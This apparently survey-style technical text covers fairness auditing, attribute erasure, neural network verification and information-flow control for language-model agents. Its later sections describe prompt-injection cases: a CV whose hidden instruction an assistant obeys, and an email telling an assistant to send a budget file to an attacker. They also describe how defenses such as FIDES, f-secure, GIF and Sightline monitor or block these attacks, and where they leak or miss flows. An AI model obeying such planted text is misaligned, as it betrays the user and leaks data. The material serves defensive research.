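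H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An association of 0 means X and Z are independent, and 1 means each determines the other. In the credit example, X is whether the applicant lives in the north. Knowing the postcode leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the group, and knowing the group leaves 0.72 bits about the postcode. The joint entropy is 1.72 bits, so the association is 1 − 1.44/1.72, or 0.16. A randomly chosen person's postcode differs from the applicant's half the time, and the postcode matters only for the half of applicants with low incomes, so the influence is 0.25.

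An auditor sets a threshold for each measure, ε for association and δ for influence, and the program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result reaches both. The bank's model fails the audit with both thresholds at 0.1 but passes if ε is raised to 0.5, even though low-income applicants from group A are four times as likely to be approved as those from group B.

The association has to hold in both directions. A model with enough inputs can usually predict any attribute from all of them together, so if predicting the attribute were sufficient, almost every learned model would count as using a proxy.

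To detect proxy use, the algorithm treats each subexpression of the program as a possible X and computes both measures on a sample of people. The auditor needs the program's code and each sampled person's protected attribute, which the model itself must not use. A person then judges whether each proxy is acceptable. Income, for instance, may be associated with a protected attribute but is directly relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. If a proxy isn't acceptable, a repair algorithm replaces a nearby expression, choosing the change that reduces accuracy the least.

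Looking inside a program can reveal proxies that don't show in its decisions. Datta and colleagues describe a retailer that advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest a pregnancy. To hide this, the retailer also sends the advertisements to customers who aren't pregnant and rarely look at advertisements. Receiving one is then no longer associated with pregnancy, but the program still contains the test on purchases, and the algorithm finds it there.

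The method has to depend on how a program is written. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- Direct use of the attribute counts as proxy use.
- Computing the attribute from other inputs counts as much as reading it.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- Inputs that are independent of the attribute can't be proxies for it.

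A developer who wants to evade detection can therefore rewrite the program. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) acknowledges this weakness and also that the algorithm misses many weak proxies that together have a strong influence. The experiments used decision trees, random forests and linear models. Deep networks would probably need new techniques because of their size. A network can also spread a proxy over many neurons, and the number of possible sets of neurons doubles with each neuron added to the network.

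### What an outside tester can learn

Customers, journalists and regulators often can't see a company's code and can only send inputs and observe outputs. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) showed that finding out whether forbidden inputs affect the outputs is then a problem of causal inference. An input has a causal effect if changing its value, with other specified inputs held fixed, changes the probability distribution of the output. They proved that a system violates probabilistic noninterference exactly when, for some fixed values of the permitted inputs, the forbidden inputs have a causal effect on the protected outputs. In the proof, they express each output as an equation in the inputs received so far, so changing a forbidden input in these equations is the same as comparing the two runs in the definition of noninterference.

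In the credit example, an applicant's group has no causal effect on the decision if the postcode is held fixed. But housing discrimination might have determined where the applicant lives, and the group would then affect the decision through the postcode. The model's noninterference condition doesn't cover this because the group's effect on the postcode occurs before the data reaches the model.

An outside tester can never be certain whether an input influences a system's outputs. If the recorded outputs seem to depend on the input, the system could still have produced the same outputs whatever it received, and if they don't, the system could be reacting only to inputs the tester did not try. The tester also can't reset a live website and run it again from the same state.

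Testers can still collect statistical evidence with a randomised experiment. Suppose a tester sends a lender ten invented applications, identical except that five, chosen at random, state group A and the other five state group B. The test statistic s is the difference between the two approval rates. A permutation test asks how often shuffling the results among the applications would give a difference at least as large:

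> p = (number of orderings π with s(π(y)) ≥ s(y)) / n!

Here y is the list of results and n is its length. If the lender approves all five applications from group A and none from group B, only one of the 252 ways to divide ten applications into two sets of five gives a difference this large, so p is 0.004. If it approves four from group A and one from group B, 26 of the divisions give a difference at least as large, and p is 0.10. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 or 0.01, so they would need a larger sample in the second case.

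Tschantz and colleagues applied this approach to Google's advertising, using separate browser sessions in place of people. In one experiment, a session visited websites about cars, then collected advertisements from a newspaper's page. In half the rounds, chosen at random, seven other sessions ran at the same time. The sessions that ran alone received 37 different advertisements in total, compared with 25 for those that ran alongside others. Three repetitions showed the same pattern. Sessions evidently affect one another, which rules out many standard statistical tests. A permutation test is still valid because it requires only that the treatments were assigned at random.

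A low p-value is evidence that the input influences the output somewhere in the system. It doesn't identify the component responsible, since Google might pass information to an advertiser that then changes its bids. It also doesn't show that the influence is typical, because a website may treat automated visitors differently. A high p-value doesn't establish noninterference, because the effect may be too small to detect with that sample or may depend on inputs nobody tried.

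What a tester can conclude also depends on which input they vary. In a study that Tschantz and colleagues re-examined, Sweeney found that searches for characteristically black first names produced more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for characteristically white ones. This is evidence that the name affected the advertisements, and the name is a proxy for race. Similarly, a tester could find that the bank's model responds to postcodes, but would need data on where each group lives to show that the postcode is a proxy for the group.

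### Training against an adversary

Developers who control training can aim for more than noninterference by removing all information about the attribute from the model's internal vectors. If the decision depends only on those vectors, it is then independent of the attribute, so every group has the same approval rate, rather than the bank's 90 and 60 per cent.

Adversarial removal tries to achieve this with a second network. An encoder h turns the input x into a vector, a classifier c uses the vector to predict the task label y, and an adversary a tries to predict the protected attribute z from the same vector. Training has two opposing goals:

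> the adversary minimises: loss(a(h(x)), z)
>
> the encoder and classifier minimise: loss(c(h(x)), y) − loss(a(h(x)), z)

In practice, a layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the vector forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back, which pushes the encoder to make the adversary's task harder. This reversal works like the negative mask weight in gradient routing.

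Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether the demographic information was gone. They had decisions such as credit scoring in mind but found no suitable public data, so they trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker, with the same design as the adversary, to recover the tweet author's race, gender or age from the encoder's vectors. The groups were balanced, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

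| Attacker's accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Race, from the sentiment model | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, from the mention model | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, from the mention model | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, from the mention model | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50 per cent in every case, so a developer who looked only at the adversary would have concluded that the removal had worked. In the sentiment model, the adversary scored 49.0 per cent and the new attacker 56.0 per cent on the same data. The attacker reached 59.7 per cent on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. The new attacker probably did better because it was trained on the output of a fixed encoder, while the adversary had to keep adjusting to an encoder that was changing to defeat it. Larger adversaries, stronger gradient reversal and several adversaries at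 once all reduced the leak, but none removed it completely. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers not to rely on adversarial training to remove a forbidden attribute.

### Erasing an attribute from linear predictors

*LEACE* (2023) uses a formula with a proven guarantee instead of training networks against each other. It aims for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can use the vectors to predict the attribute with a lower average loss than one that always gives the same answer. This must hold for every convex loss, including those normally used to fit linear classifiers. The paper proves that it holds exactly when the mean vector is the same for every group, or equivalently when no component of the vectors covaries with the attribute.

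Many transformations would make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

> r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − mean of x)

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this removes a single direction from a vector that may have hundreds of dimensions.

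Groups with equal means can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half of group A has the value −1 and half has +1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both means are 0, so the best linear predictor of group gives the value no weight, but a nonlinear predictor can square it and identify every person's group. If the groups are the same size, even the rule "above 0.5 means group A" is right 75 per cent of the time. The guarantee covers average loss, not the accuracy of a linear score with a cut-off chosen by hand.

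*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on vectors that four image models produced from photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes. It reports the AUROC, which is the probability that an attacker rates a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear attacker scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE's theorem requires. On new data, linear attackers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, and small nonlinear networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

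They also found a conflict between erasing an attribute and keeping the information needed for a related task. Their medical example used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The vectors should help diagnose a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. The lung had collapsed in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of the others. A score that averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube, would therefore average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest, which violates LEACE's condition that the means be equal. To make them equal, the eraser must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or make the score depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

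In the experiment, LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, but an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. A common audit would have missed this leak because an attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, which is below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. The vectors therefore appeared to reveal nothing extra.

He and colleagues propose a variant that removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. It raised the linear diagnosis score to 0.865 and left the attacker's score about the same as before, at 0.767. Nonlinear attackers can defeat this version too, but its goal is more suitable, since anyone allowed to know the diagnosis can already infer something about the tube. A lender must likewise choose whether to erase what a permitted factor, such as income, reveals about an applicant's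 group.

### Proving that the attribute never changes a decision

Some networks keep the protected attribute as an input, and a buyer or regulator may want proof that it never affects a decision. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a verifier that can prove or refute this. The verifier considers a whole region of possible applicants at once and computes lower and upper bounds on the network's output score for each value of the attribute. If the bounds place both scores above the approval threshold, or both below it, changing the attribute can't change the decision for anyone in the region. If they place one score above and the other below, the attribute changes the decision for everyone there. Otherwise the verifier splits the region in two and checks each half.

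A small hiring network illustrates the procedure. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and up to five years of experience, and it accepts applicants whose output is above 0. Over all applicants, the output bounds are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so they don't show whether gender can change a decision. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the bounds are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men, so the network accepts all these applicants whatever their gender. The first split therefore shows that gender doesn't affect the decision for 12 of the 30 combinations of score and experience.

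The largest network tested predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and had six inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons. In 101 seconds, FairQuant proved that race made no difference to the decision for 97.6 per cent of possible inputs and changed it for the other 2.4 per cent. On five German credit networks with 20 inputs and up to 124 neurons, it proved that age made no difference for 33 to 99.8 per cent of inputs. It found counterexamples in all 32 networks tested, so none satisfied noninterference for the protected attribute.

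These percentages count every possible combination of inputs equally, including combinations that no real applicant has. The proofs also cover only the yes-or-no decision, so a lender that used the network's score to set interest rates could still charge different rates to two people who differ only in the forbidden attribute.

*NNV3* (2026), a more recent verifier, analysed networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons trained on census data. For 87 to 89 per cent of the people tested, it proved in less than a second per person that changing the sensitive attribute alone would not change the decision. It offers a probabilistic mode for networks too large to analyse exactly.

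Other methods change the network to make a proof possible. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from networks that an existing verifier has proved fair for every possible input, although these initial networks are less accurate. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a trained network so that changing the attribute provably makes no difference to the output for a chosen set of people. The repair removed an average of 93 per cent of the unfairness over the entire input space, but the proof covers only the chosen set.

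### Why large networks resist proof

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking noninterference amounts to checking whether two networks are equivalent. Both are copies of the original network, with the same public inputs but separate secret inputs. The original satisfies noninterference if and only if the two copies always produce the same output. Existing tools for proving equivalence can therefore check noninterference, but they have the same difficulty with large networks.

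*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that neural network verification is NP-hard in general. Every known exact method can therefore take exponential time in the worst case. In a network whose neurons output zero for negative inputs, each neuron is either on or off, so fifty neurons have up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵. Comparing two runs may require considering pairs of these patterns. Checking every possible applicant is no easier, because one of the German credit networks accepts more than 435 trillion different inputs.

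Computing bounds avoids checking every case, but the bounds become less precise from layer to layer. If x lies between 0 and 1, bounding each term of x − x separately gives a range of −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. A verifier loses precision in the same way when it bounds two runs separately and doesn't account for the inputs they share, which are most of them. It may then report a violation that doesn't exist.

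*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces such false alarms by also bounding the difference between the two runs at every neuron. When the bounds are too loose, the method considers positive and negative differences separately. This solved more problems than splitting on individual neurons, but it still relies on approximation and can fail to prove a true property. Each further split can double the number of cases.

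Large language models add another difficulty, because their input has no separate field for race or gender. A verifier can change the protected attribute in a credit application by switching one number from 0 to 1, but a letter may reveal that attribute through a name, a dialect or a remark about a school. Anyone attempting a proof would first have to specify which pairs of letters differ only in the protected attribute.

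## Measuring how much each part of a prompt affects the answer

Without a mask, every token in a prompt may affect every later one, because attention gives each readable position a nonzero weight. A tracker that must never miss an influence therefore has to label the answer with the join of all the labels in the prompt, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) does for tool-using assistants. One stranger's email among fifty trusted documents makes the answer untrusted, even if the user only asked about office hours. The assistant then rereads its answer, and the label spreads to whatever it writes next.

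*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studies this label creep in multi-agent systems and notes that precise tracking through a model's output remains difficult. FLOWSEAL, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), keeps the pessimistic labels and relies on a separate check before release. Other researchers try to give the answer a less restrictive label, either by regenerating it from fewer inputs or by measuring which inputs affected it.

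### Answering again from fewer documents

A model often doesn't need every document it receives. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how many people live in New York City. A search returns a trusted page that gives a figure of about 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives around 8 million. Joining the two pages' labels makes the answer untrusted, although the trusted page alone would have been enough.

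Their system works as follows:

1. The model answers the question from all the documents, C. Call this answer y.
2. For a less restrictive label L′, the system keeps only the documents that L′ allows, C′, and computes the perplexity of y given those documents.
3. If y is still nearly as probable, the system accepts L′ and looks for an even less restrictive label.
4. The model answers the question again from the smaller set. The system returns this new answer, y′, with the label L′ and discards y.

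The test in the third step is:

> perplexity of y given C′ − perplexity of y given C ≤ λ

In the tests with assistants, λ was 0.2. If y has a perplexity of 1.30 with both pages and 1.35 with only the trusted one, the difference of 0.05 is below λ, so the answer can be labeled trusted. If only the untrusted page gave the population, removing that page might raise the perplexity to 4, and the answer would stay untrusted. The search covers labels rather than subsets of documents, so with two labels it needs only one such comparison.

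The fourth step is essential. Suppose the public documents support "Yes" and "Certainly" equally well, and a secret document determined which one the model wrote. Removing the secret document would hardly change the perplexity of either word, so the test would pass, and returning y would reveal a secret bit. The wording of y′ can't reveal it, because the model wrote y′ without the secret document. If the search makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it, the answer may be worse, but its text will still depend only on documents that its label allows.

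Siddiqui and colleagues tested the system on 40 conversations with a tool-using assistant. A less restrictive label was possible in 20 of them, and the system found it in 17 using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in 19 using the 70-billion-parameter version. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 and 16 cases, respectively. A harder test had 3,465 questions about pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles, and the label could be improved for 647 of them. The system found the right label for 57 per cent of these with the smaller model, but only 39 per cent with the larger one. In 23 per cent of the labels it improved with the smaller model, the system had dropped an article that the reference answer needed.

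### The choice of label as an implicit flow

The safety argument covers the text of the new answer but not the choice of label, which depends on y and therefore on all the documents. An outsider who is allowed to see only public answers can exploit this. In the next example, the outsider asks a company's assistant whether layoffs are planned. The assistant has a secret memo and a public press release that says none are planned.

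| | Memo says no layoffs | Memo says 500 layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from both documents | None are planned | 500 are planned |
| That answer, given the press release alone | Probable | Improbable |
| Label the system chooses | Public | Secret |
| What the outsider receives | None are planned | Nothing |

The words "none are planned" come entirely from the press release, but the outsider can tell what the memo says from whether an answer arrives. This is an implicit flow, like the skipped assignment in the two-line program. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (Buiras, Stefan and Russo, 2015) describes the same problem in ordinary programs. It uses four lines of code much like Fenton's to show that a label that changes depending on a secret can leak that secret. The paper's remedy is to give each label its own label. This second label protects the information that determined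 the first. By that rule, the label "public" in the left column is itself secret, and the outsider may not learn that the system chose it.

With two labels, the choice of label reveals at most one bit per question, but an outsider can ask many questions. More labels allow a larger leak. In one of Siddiqui and colleagues' tests, each of 14 documents had its own label. These combine into about 16,000 possible labels, so the choice could reveal up to 14 bits.

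The same flow can let an untrusted page prevent an answer from being labelled trusted, even though the page can't supply any part of an answer that has that label. This can stop an assistant that acts only on trusted answers from acting. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could degrade the service this way by adding distracting text.

A system can avoid the leak by fixing the label before it reads any restricted document. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that when the required label is known in advance, a program can skip the search and retrieve only permitted documents. They also compare their method with secure multi-execution, which runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data for that level. If each audience always receives the output of its own run, the outsider gets "none are planned" whatever the memo contains. That satisfies noninterference,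 but the answer may be false. Secure multi-execution would also work when an answer's readers are not yet known, since the program could store one version for each label.

### Flow as a number of bits

Instead of answering again, which changes the output, a system can keep the output and estimate how much each input contributed to it. Quantitative information flow, a branch of IFC, replaces the yes-or-no test of noninterference with a measurement, usually the number of bits by which an output reduces an observer's uncertainty about a secret. For example, a random four-digit PIN has about 13.3 bits of uncertainty, and a single guess at a login screen reveals 0.0015 bits on average.

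Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, apply this idea to language models. GIF stands for Geometric Information Flow. It measures the flow from a span of the prompt, such as one sentence, to the next token of the output. A prompt has no natural probability distribution over alternative sentences, so the method creates uncertainty artificially by adding random noise U to the span's embedding. Each number in the embedding gets independent Gaussian noise with variance τ, and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. The flow is the mutual information between the noise and the next token Y:

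> I(U; Y) = H(average of the next-token distributions) − average of H(next-token distribution)

H is entropy, as before, and both averages are over the noise. If the noise never changes the model's probabilities, the two terms are equal and the flow is zero. The flow is large if different noise samples make the model put high probability on different tokens.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, because it would require averaging over noise in thousands of dimensions. GIF approximates it from the slopes at the present prompt. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of slopes that gives the change in the model's last internal vector for a small change in the span's embedding. Let W be the table of weights that turns this vector into a score, or logit, for each token, and let p be the resulting list of probabilities. The measure is then:

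> F = diag(p) − p pᵀ
>
> M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J
>
> capacity = ½ log₂ det(I + τM)

F is the Fisher matrix of the softmax, which measures how much a small change in the logits changes the probabilities. M combines these steps, so it measures how much each small change in the embedding changes the output distribution. The last line is the exact mutual information for a linear channel with Gaussian noise, a simpler system that responds to small changes in the same way as the model.

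For example, suppose a model has two equally likely tokens and a one-dimensional input, and raising the input by one unit raises the first token's logit by 2 without changing the second's. Only one entry of F matters, ½ × (1 − ½) = ¼, so M = 2 × ¼ × 2 = 1, and with τ = 1 the capacity is ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. The mutual information, computed numerically, is about 0.33 bits, so the capacity overestimates it here. With τ = 15, the capacity is 2 bits, although a choice between two tokens can carry at most one bit.

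The result also depends on the model's confidence. If the first token already had a probability of 99 per cent, the input would move the logit exactly as far as before, but the entry of F would be 0.0099, M about 0.04, and the capacity 0.03 bits.

### Finding the injected sentence

Štorek and colleagues illustrate GIF with an assistant that screens job applicants. Its system prompt requires five years of professional experience with Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant follows it. GIF measures 82 bits of flow into the recommendation from the injected instruction, 27 from the system prompt and 16 from the remaining text. The ranking is more informative than the amounts, because the amounts are capacities computed for artificial noise and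 don't count the facts that reached the output.

The larger tests also use rankings. Computing M exactly would take thousands of backward passes through the network for each output token, so the software estimates the sum of M's diagonal entries with a few random probes. The token ranking from one probe had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the exact ranking, and eight probes raised this to 0.986.

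Six open models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families, with 8 to 120 billion weights, ran tasks from AgentDojo, MSB and AgentDAM. The first two collections contain prompt injections, and AgentDAM tests whether an assistant reveals private data while using websites. For each action, the researchers took the 50 tokens with the highest scores and counted how many belonged to the known injection or private text. The table shows how well this count separated runs with a violation from runs without one, averaged over the models. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

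| | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Gradient of the chosen token's logit | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| RTBAS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

RTBAS, an earlier method, relies on attention weights. GIF clearly outperformed it, but a plain gradient did almost as well as GIF, so most of GIF's advantage in these tests comes from using gradients rather than from the information theory. With only the top five tokens, GIF's lead over the plain gradient was still at most 0.03. On a sample of the same runs, GIF scored 0.91, while GPT-5.5, asked to pick out the influential tokens, scored 0.87 at about nine times the cost.

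These scores depend on knowing in advance which tokens are malicious. In practice, someone has to decide whether a strong influence is acceptable. Štorek and colleagues give the highlighted passages to a second language model to make that decision.

GIF needs a model's weights, which companies often keep private. The researchers therefore tried analysing AgentDojo runs of Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B with a Qwen 3 model of 0.6 billion weights. This substitution changed the final detection scores by at most 0.9 percentage points, so an injected command evidently has a detectable influence on quite different models. But the slopes of a small model don't limit the flow through a larger one. The theorem about GIF therefore doesn't apply to the larger model when the measurements come from a substitute.

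### What the theorem leaves open

Štorek and colleagues proved their main result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It states that, for a model that is smooth enough near the present prompt:

> I(U; Y) ≤ capacity + o(τ) as τ → 0

Here o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as the noise shrinks. The capacity is therefore an upper bound in the limit as changes shrink to zero. The theorem doesn't bound the error for any particular amount of noise, such as τ = 1. An attacker can replace one word with another, but the theorem doesn't cover this kind of change either, because it moves the embedding by a fixed distance.

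A loan assistant with a single neuron shows the difference. Its prompt contains one word about the applicant's credit record, with a one-dimensional embedding e. The word "poor" has e = −1 and "good" has e = 1. The assistant answers "approve" or "refuse", and the logit of "approve" relative to "refuse" is:

> 10 × max(0, e) − 5

With "poor" in the prompt, the logit is −5 and the probability of approval is 0.7 per cent. The function is flat there, since max(0, e) is zero for every negative e. J and M are therefore zero, and GIF gives a flow of zero for every τ. Replacing "poor" with "good" raises the logit to 5 and the probability of approval to 99.3 per cent. The answer depends on this word, so the assistant violates the noninterference condition for prompts.

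The theorem still holds for this assistant. The noise has an effect only if it pushes e above 0, which takes a change of ten standard deviations when τ is 0.01. The true flow is then practically zero, which matches GIF's result. When τ is 1, the noise crosses the threshold 16 per cent of the time and the true flow is about 0.28 bits, but the capacity is still zero, so it is no longer an upper bound on the flow.

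Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that this failure can also occur without flat stretches, when a model is nearly certain of its answer. In their example, one token has a logit of 20u and the other a logit of 0. At u = 1, the sum that GIF estimates is less than one millionth, yet changing u to −1 reverses the answer. The sum is so small because the entries of the matrix F shrink towards zero as one token's probability approaches 1. Confident answers are common; for one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B gave all other tokens a combined probability of less than 1 per cent. A company might want to track what influences such answers, for example a firm "approve" or "refuse".

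A measurement of zero flow from part of a prompt does not establish noninterference, which requires that changing that part would leave the output unchanged. Štorek and colleagues describe an assistant that turned a user's private notes into a public comment. The comment named a neighbour but left out a home address, and GIF measured zero flow from the address, which they present as a certificate that it did not leak. The address is indeed absent, but the zero can't rule out that a different address would have changed the comment.

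### Sightline: a bound on the average miss

Xu and colleagues study ordinary programs that fill in a prompt template with values, such as a customer's question or a retrieved document, and then use the model's output. They ask which of these values the output reflects. In their collection, 12 to 14 per cent of the values weren't reflected in the output at all, so a tracker that joins the labels of all the values restricts some outputs unnecessarily.

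The Sightline tool runs an open model once over the recorded prompt and output. For each attention head, it records how much the output positions attended to each value. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per value. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, combines these numbers into a score for how likely the output is to have used the value.

Since only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, a value that no later position attends to can have no first-order effect on the output. But every value gets some attention, and Xu and colleagues prove that a tiny amount doesn't establish that the output is independent of the value. A word's own content helps determine how much attention it gets, so a head may give almost no attention to the present word but full attention to its replacement. In their example, the present word gets about two billionths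 of the attention, and replacing it still changes the answer. They compare this to an implicit flow through a program branch that did not run. They found no such extreme case in practice. Each of the 11,746 values that Qwen3-8B used got at least 1 per cent of the attention in 11 or more heads.

Since no score can certify independence, Sightline limits how often it misses a flow. It groups the labelled examples into families, each consisting of a code repository and its copies, and picks one true flow at random from each. With n families and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score among these flows, where:

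> k = α(n + 1), rounded down

With 999 families and α = 1 per cent, k is 10. If a new family resembles the others, the score of a flow picked from it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

The argument assumes that the families are exchangeable, which means that the new one is no more likely than any other to be unusual. This may not hold for a company whose prompts differ greatly from those in public repositories, and it certainly does not hold for an attacker who writes text to get a low score. The bound is also an average, so a tool could satisfy it while missing every flow in one program out of a hundred. In a test on Qwen3-8B that allowed 5 per cent of flows to be missed, Sightline missed 10 per cent of the flows in the most confident fifth of outputs, and GIF missed 27 per cent.

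The measured miss rate also depends on what counts as a flow. Three language models labelled each example by majority vote, based on whether the output visibly reflected a value. Influence that leaves no visible trace, such as a secret that makes the model choose "Certainly" over "Yes", may not count as a flow, so missing it wouldn't raise the measured miss rate.

Within these limits, Sightline worked well. Xu and colleagues tested it on four models and 2,103 repository families that its training had not included. With the miss rate set to 1 per cent, it correctly removed 44 to 66 per cent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best of seven other methods removed 22 to 38 per cent. When calibrated on a different collection of programs, Sightline removed 44 to 60 per cent and still missed about 1 per cent of flows. Both tests used plausible prompt values invented by a language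 model, because the programs' real inputs weren't available.

On AgentDojo, Sightline removed half the unnecessary labels from a Qwen3-8B assistant's actions. A rule that blocked any consequential action with an untrusted label then stopped all 34 attacks. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 8 per cent. AgentDojo's attacks were also not designed to evade Sightline.

Both GIF and Sightline leave the original answer in place, so when they miss an influence, the answer is mislabeled. A developer could instead use their scores to decide which inputs to remove, then have the model answer again without them, as Siddiqui and colleagues' system does. If the scores missed an influence, the answer would be less useful, but the removed text could not affect its wording. The choice of what to remove would still be an implicit flow, because the scores depend on the restricted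 text.

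## Tracking labels around a language model

The pessimistic rule gives a model's answer the join of all the labels in its prompt. A system that follows it treats the model as a black box, so it doesn't need to estimate which inputs the model used, and it can check the labels before the assistant acts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares the model to a program that an operating system doesn't trust, whose every request must be checked. Security then depends on the labels, the code that joins them and the code that checks each action, so a developer can replace the model without revisiting the security argument.

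### From an email to a blocked call

An assistant with tools works in a loop. The model receives the conversation so far and either answers the user or outputs a tool call, such as one to read an email or send a file. An ordinary program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. FIDES, a system Microsoft researchers built in 2025 and described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adds labels to this loop. Each label marks data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. The join of two labels works as before for trust and keeps only the readers on both lists.

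In its basic form, the loop applies four rules:

> context label = join of the labels of all messages so far
>
> label of the model's reply = context label
>
> label of a tool call and of its arguments = label of the reply that asked for it
>
> label of a tool's result = join of the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read

Before running a call, the program checks two policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who would receive the data is on the data's list of readers.

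Suppose Alice asks her assistant to read her latest email and then send a budget file to her colleague Bo. The email is from Mallory and contains a hidden instruction to send the file to Mallory instead. Only Alice and Bo may read the file.

| Event | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|
| Alice's request arrives | Trusted; anyone may read |
| The email tool returns Mallory's message | Untrusted; Alice and Mallory |
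| The file tool returns the budget | Untrusted; Alice |
| The model asks to send the budget to Mallory | The program blocks the call |

Both policies forbid the last call, whether or not the model noticed the trick. One forbids it because the call comes from an untrusted context, and the other because Mallory is not on the list of readers. With only the policy on readers, Mallory could still steer the assistant into other actions, but not into sending her the budget.

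The program would also block the call that Alice wanted, because Bo isn't on the list of readers either and the context would be untrusted even if the email were harmless. In this basic loop, one email from a stranger blocks every consequential action for the rest of the conversation.

### Keeping the email in a variable

FIDES slows this spread by hiding data from the model that plans tool calls. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context's, the program stores it under a name such as #read_emails_0 and adds only the name to the conversation. The model hasn't received the hidden text, so the context keeps its old label.

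In Alice's case, the email and the budget both go into variables. The model asks to send the budget to Bo and gives the name of the budget's variable as the file. The program then replaces that name with the budget's content and label. The call is trusted and Bo may read the budget, so both policies allow it. Because the call and its arguments now have separate labels, a policy can also require a trusted recipient but accept a message based on an untrusted web page.

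If Alice wants a summary of the email, the planning model can pass the variable to a second, isolated model with no tools. The summary goes into a new variable, which the planning model can forward without reading. Mallory's text could still make the summary false or empty, but it couldn't change the recipient.

This works for what the FIDES paper calls data-independent tasks, where the same sequence of calls is right whatever the data contains. "Do the tasks on my to-do list" is not one of them, because the model has to read the list to know which tools to call. Opening the variable that holds the list gives the context the list's label, unless the system accepts a restricted answer such as yes or no. In AgentDojo, the test of tool-using assistants, 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks are data dependent, compared with about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack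 tasks.

A model can still learn something about text that is hidden from it. In the experiments, each field of each email became a separate variable, so the model could see how many emails there were. A stranger can therefore change what the model receives by sending another email, without changing the context label.

### Plans made from trusted input alone

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) had already proposed a stricter design, f-secure, whose planner can never open untrusted data. The planner is a language model that writes one step at a time. A rule-based program executes each step, and a monitor passes only trusted results back to the planner. In one example, a user wants the assistant to notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The assistant finds two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one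 from an attacker. The monitor passes on only the two trusted emails, which give the planner enough information to send the notice.

Let π be the sequence of steps, q the user's request, and Q₁ and Q₂ two versions of all the information the system can reach. Wu and colleagues state their guarantee as a form of noninterference for the plan:

> if Q₁ and Q₂ agree on all trusted information: P(π | q, Q₁) = P(π | q, Q₂)

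The condition doesn't protect the data that the plan handles, so a hostile page can still corrupt the summary of that page. Error handling also leaves a gap, because the monitor requests another step from the planner when one fails. An attacker whose malformed file makes some steps fail can influence which steps end up in the plan. The threat model excludes attacks that make a tool unavailable, and the theorem depends on that exclusion.

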